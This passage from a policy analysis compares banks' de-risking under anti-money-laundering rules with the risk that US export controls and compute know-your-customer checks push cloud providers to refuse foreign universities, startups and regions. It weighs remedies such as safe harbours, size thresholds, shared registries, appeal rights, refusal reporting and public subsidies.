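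The high-risk signs that Egan and Heim proposed could make such refusals more likely if providers used them for other purposes. Egan and Heim meant a manager's post at a foreign research institution to be one factor in a report on a very large customer. If providers refused small orders because of it, they would exclude many academics who work across borders.

The list of arms-embargoed countries is another problem, because it has long included Somalia and Lebanon as well as China and Russia. Research groups in Somalia and Lebanon are unlikely to rent 760 chips, but they bring in so little business that few providers would lose much by blocking every country on the list.

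### Startups

Startups are probably more likely than universities to be turned away by providers that the rules allow to serve them. BIS requires a licence only where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. But it tells data centres to investigate much more broadly, for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons from those countries. A Singapore startup with a Chinese minority investor may be free to rent chips, but the provider still has to trace its shareholders and may have to do so again after each funding round.

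Lawyers' advice could lead providers to exclude even more customers. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, Wise (2026) discussed a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access, and told companies to expect more scrutiny of cloud services for foreign users, "particularly those with potential ties to China". Potential ties are a much looser test than the location of a company's headquarters. A cautious provider might turn away a startup because of a founder's previous employer, and the startup could not resolve this by applying for a licence, since the law would not require one.

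### Regions

In this case, the government orders more of the exclusion itself. The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have an elevated risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs permission to buy chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without a licence. Researchers in Malaysia can still rent from the American company, so the region need not lose access to computing power. But its own providers may lose business, and its users will have fewer suppliers.

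The government had earlier planned a much wider system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 favoured 18 countries and limited exports to most others. Export Compliance Daily lists the 18 as mostly European states, plus allies such as Japan, Canada and Australia. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the rule's exemption for small orders at 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s, so a university in Kenya or Chile could have bought a sizeable cluster. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

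Cautious suppliers could still extend the regional restrictions. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. A chip supplier might avoid a country it expects BIS to penalise next, even before any government tells it to. Correspondent banks similarly withdrew more from countries that FATF had repeatedly listed.

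Tan describes a drawback for the United States. Vetting users raises costs and reduces revenue, so data centres in third countries may switch to Chinese chips that come without such duties. Chinese firms currently have few chips to export, which limits the switch. It also means that customers whom American suppliers refuse may have to wait some time for a substitute.

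## What was tried against de-risking and what would carry over to compute

A bank keeps a customer when the margin r exceeds the cost of checks c plus the expected penalty pF. A remedy for de-risking therefore has to raise the margin, lower the cost of checks or the expected penalty, or make refusal costly too. The first remedies were statements meant to reassure banks about penalties, and most came from bodies that did not impose those penalties.

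### Guidance and safe harbours

FATF followed its 2014 call for case-by-case decisions with guidance on correspondent banking in October 2016. In it, FATF repeated that correspondents need not check their respondents' customers, and added that they should follow up only on transactions that look unusual or suspicious. *Policy Responses to De-risking* (Woodsome, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2018) reviews this and other reforms for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. It also describes an August 2016 fact sheet in which the US Treasury and federal bank regulators assured banks that the largest fines "generally involved a sustained pattern of serious violations".

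The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell doubted that this would change banks' minds. The Justice Department, state bank regulators and local prosecutors had not signed the fact sheet, and words such as "generally" left room for exceptions. In the earlier example, an account loses the bank $1,000 a year because of an expected penalty of $2,000. If half of that expected penalty came from the signatories and they removed their half entirely, the bank would only break even. Correspondent links kept disappearing after 2016, though they might have disappeared faster without the guidance.

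FATF (2025) went beyond advising banks and changed its standards for countries, which must now allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is lower. Supervisors must also take into account what a bank has done to reduce its risks, so that they do not push it to do more than the rules require. However, Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) notes that FATF's June 2025 guidance on financial inclusion is non-binding. Simpler checks lower c. If they halved it to $2,000 in the example, the account would earn the bank $1,000 a year. But the bank has to trust that no one will hold a light check against it later, because that profit disappears if p rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 33,000.

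New standards can also take years to reach bank examiners. In 2016 FATF stopped describing charities as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist financing. Two years later, according to Woodsome and colleagues, US examiners were still using a manual that did not reflect the change.

For compute, the government could offer a safe harbour that protects a provider from penalties if it follows a stated procedure. This would bring p close to zero for a careful provider, but only if it bound federal prosecutors as well as BIS. The idea is mainly an inference from the banking record. The closest official proposal was in the Department of Commerce's 2024 draft rule, which would have let the department exempt a provider from identity checks if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse.

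The main objection is that a published procedure shows evaders what they have to satisfy. A Chinese developer could set up a shell company in Singapore with flawless paperwork, and a provider that had completed every step would have little reason to look further. The protection could lapse if the provider ignored a warning sign, such as payment from an undisclosed parent company. The list of warning signs would have to be short and specific, because a vague one would bring back the uncertainty the safe harbour was meant to remove.

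### A size threshold

Egan and Heim proposed checks only for very large customers, and BIS has set a much lower threshold of about 760 H100 chips. The banking record suggests two additions that would make such a threshold more useful to small customers. The rule could state that orders below a certain size do not count towards a data centre's total, and that providers do not have to run compute KYC checks on them. Providers would still have to screen names against sanctions lists, which software can do cheaply. For the university group in the earlier example, c and p would both fall to almost zero, and the provider would keep nearly all of its $2,000 margin.

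An exemption like this gives customers a reason to split their orders, as bank customers split their transactions. A developer that wanted 7,700 chips could rent 700 through each of eleven shell companies. Splitting is harder when training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and a provider may notice heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. It is much easier when running a finished model for users, since each copy needs only a few chips. A size threshold is therefore safer if the government mainly wants to control training than if it wants to control all use of AI chips.

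### Supervising the firms in between

A bank takes less risk in serving a money transfer operator that a public inspector has already examined. Good supervision lowers p, and it can also lower c if the bank is allowed to rely on the inspector's findings. In the United States, a 2014 law allowed the Treasury to rely on examinations by state supervisors, and states have worked to coordinate their inspections. But Woodsome and colleagues found in 2018 that many operators and charities still had trouble getting or keeping bank services.

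Supervision can also confirm a bank's fears. In 2017 the British government lowered its rating of the terrorist-financing risk from charities and praised the work of charity regulators. In the same assessment, it raised its rating of the money-laundering risk from money service businesses from medium to high because their compliance had not improved. The largest firms tended to have robust controls, but many small ones did not. A sector-wide rating doesn't help a bank tell which firms have robust controls, so supervisors would need to share results for individual firms.

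In the compute counterpart, a public agency or approved auditor would inspect each chip reseller's checks, and every large operator could rely on the result. A small reseller would then be less likely to lose its supplier because auditing it cost more than its contract earned. This too is an inference from banking. However, evaders would look for the laxest approved reseller, and operators would have little reason to question the approval. Inspectors would therefore have to return regularly, which would be hard for an agency already stretched by its work on physical exports.

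### Shared identity checks

When a company has accounts at five banks, all five collect much the same documents. A KYC utility stores customer information centrally so that each bank doesn't have to collect it separately, which lowers c. Woodsome and colleagues report that more than 4,500 financial institutions had joined SWIFT's registry by mid-2017. They found no such service for money transfer operators, although those firms had lost accounts on a large scale.

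Singapore tried to build a shared know-your-customer (KYC) utility for all types of corporate customers. Menon (2018), then head of the country's central bank, announced a pause in the speech *Singapore FinTech* because the system would have cost banks more than it saved them. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project* attributed the problem to the expense of bringing different banks together and designing one system for every type of client, and suggested starting smaller.

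Even with a cheap utility, banks would still face much of the expected penalty. Under international guidance, they may gather information from a utility but remain responsible for the checks. If the utility's information is wrong, the bank may be fined.

Pooled information can also make a customer look riskier. In Mexico, banks have reported all outgoing international transfers to the central bank since March 2016 and can look up certain statistics on their own customers. Banco de México's *Mexican authorities' actions to support efficient provision of correspondent banking services* (2017) gives the example of a firm that had sent about $206,000 through one bank and $48.2 million through another. The first bank, seeing only its own records, would have taken the firm for a small customer. Learning about the other transfers may justify more checks, but it may also lead a bank to drop a customer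 it would otherwise have kept.

A shared register for compute would help startups most, since every provider now has to trace their owners separately. Singapore's experience suggests beginning with one group, such as universities or venture-funded companies. If the register also recorded how many chips each customer rented, it could reveal split orders, much as the Mexican database reveals a firm's true size. Three rentals of 300 chips from different providers would show up as 900. But it would not catch shell companies whose common owner stays hidden. Customers may also object that their chip use reveals their research plans to competitors, so a government body would be better placed to hold the totals than a group of rival cloud companies.

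### Reasons, appeals and rights to service

EU law makes refusal harder. Consumers who live legally in the EU have a right to a basic payment account, provided that the bank can meet its AML duties. If d is the expected cost to the bank of a wrongful refusal, including lawsuits and fines, the bank keeps the customer when

r + d > c + pF

In the running example, any d above $1,000 would be enough.

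The right to a basic account can require a bank to assess a customer's individual risk before turning him away. In 2022 a Slovenian bank refused such an account to a man on a US sanctions list. According to Skadden's *European Court of Justice* (2026), he had never been convicted of the offence behind the listing, and neither the UN, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. No European government had ordered the refusal, so it was the bank's own decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banking services* (2026) announced in June that the listing alone could not justify the refusal and that the bank first had to assess the man's individual risk.

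Only consumers have the right to a basic account, so it does not help a money transfer firm or a charity. A separate EU provision requires member states to ensure that payment firms can get bank accounts on objective terms. Banks must give consumers reasons for closing an account, but AML rules forbid them to tip off a customer they have reported. Bird & Bird's *EBA opinion on de-risking* describes this conflict, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) wanted EU lawmakers to address. The Vixio news service reports that the EBA also proposed a review or complaint procedure inside banks.

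The strongest objection to forced service is that it weakens crime control, because a bank that must justify every refusal will keep some launderers whom it suspects on thin evidence. The EU limits this danger by letting AML duties override the right to an account, but that also gives cautious banks an excuse to refuse customers. Requiring banks to assess each customer individually makes the excuse harder to use but raises c.

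The United States has taken a different route since August 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order against "debanking", which means closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. The order directed regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the harm a bank might suffer from being associated with a customer (Nelson and Moran, *Executive Order Briefing*, 2025). Two of the main bank regulators adopted a rule to that effect in April 2026 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026).

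One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reviewed the nine largest national banks it supervises and reported in October 2026 that all nine had adopted policies that could have restricted access on such grounds. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets among the affected sectors. The head of the OCC said that banks need not serve everyone but must judge each customer on "objective, risk-based criteria".

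This policy will probably do little for the customers that de-risking has hit hardest. It removes reputation risk as a reason for refusal, but a small money transfer firm remains as expensive to check as before, and the penalty for an AML failure stays the same. Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* points out that banks may also suffer later for following what the same regulators require today. A bank in that position might turn away doubtful customers so that it never has to justify dropping them.

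A full right to rent AI chips would be hard to enforce, because a provider can truthfully say it has none free. A right to be told the reasons for a refusal and to have it reviewed is more practical, and the banking record suggests limiting this right to customers the provider can legally serve. The provider would name the type of problem, such as unclear ownership or a missing document, and someone other than the original reviewer would reconsider the case within a fixed time. A startup refused because of a founder's former employer could then at least contest the decision. The objection is that detailed reasons would help evaders learn what to hide. Broad categories reduce this risk, but they give honest customers less to respond to.

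### Counting refusals

When the Center for Global Development first called for reforms in 2015, many policymakers doubted that de-risking was serious, citing the lack of hard evidence. Woodsome and colleagues found that the problem persisted for money transfer operators in 2018. American banks usually did not identify the remittances that went through these firms, so the Treasury could not measure the effect of closing the firms' accounts.

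Compute providers could avoid similar gaps in their own data by regularly publishing the number of refusals by country, type of customer and size of order. They would also need to publish the number of applications, since 50 refusals out of 100 is a much higher rate than 50 out of 10,000. The count should include customers who gave up after repeated requests for documents, because many charities faced delays and paperwork from their banks more often than account closures.

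Counting refusals would not change a provider's reasons for refusing customers, but it would let officials see whether a rule excludes more people than they intended. The count would be most useful if it began before the first large penalty, so that officials had a baseline. The main problem is that customers who expect a refusal do not apply, and a provider that blocks a whole country on its website would report no refusals there. Shell companies that apply repeatedly could also inflate the count. Providers would therefore have to list the countries they block, and officials would need to survey researchers and startups as a check.

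### Public support where the market withdraws

Some customers will remain unprofitable however clear the rules are. Governments can pay for their access, which in effect adds a subsidy to r. The Pacific islands are the main example, because their banks handle small volumes and lost many correspondents. In 2024 Australia agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of the Australian bank ANZ's Pacific business, and ANZ committed to staying in the region for ten years. The World Bank approved a US$68 million project that year to help Pacific countries keep their correspondent links. It is too early to judge either scheme. A subsidy does not by itself make customers easier to check. Woodsome and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund finding that Pacific money transfer operators struggled to identify customers because their countries lacked national identity systems.

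A subsidy can also go towards c, the cost of checks. In 2015 the Center for Global Development suggested that donors might pay third parties to verify customers whom banks found unprofitable, and by 2018 the World Bank was exploring a shared store of information on charities. A government could pay for checks on foreign universities and small AI companies. In the earlier example, the provider loses $1,000 on a university group when there is a small risk of a penalty. Paying the full $1,000 cost of the checks would only bring the provider to break-even, so the government would have to add a little more or also reduce the risk to make the group profitable.

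Governments already fund compute for researchers, though not as a remedy for compute KYC. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, gives researchers based in the United States access to computing power. Researchers abroad, who are more likely to lose access under export rules, would need their own governments or an international body to pay. A public cluster in Malaysia, for example, may also need a US licence to obtain chips.

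The strongest objection to public access is that it could make private refusals easier to defend, because a provider could send every small foreign customer to the public cluster. The cluster would have to decide whom to admit with the same incomplete information and perhaps greater political pressure to refuse. Supporting customer checks avoids some of these problems, since customers can still choose among private providers.
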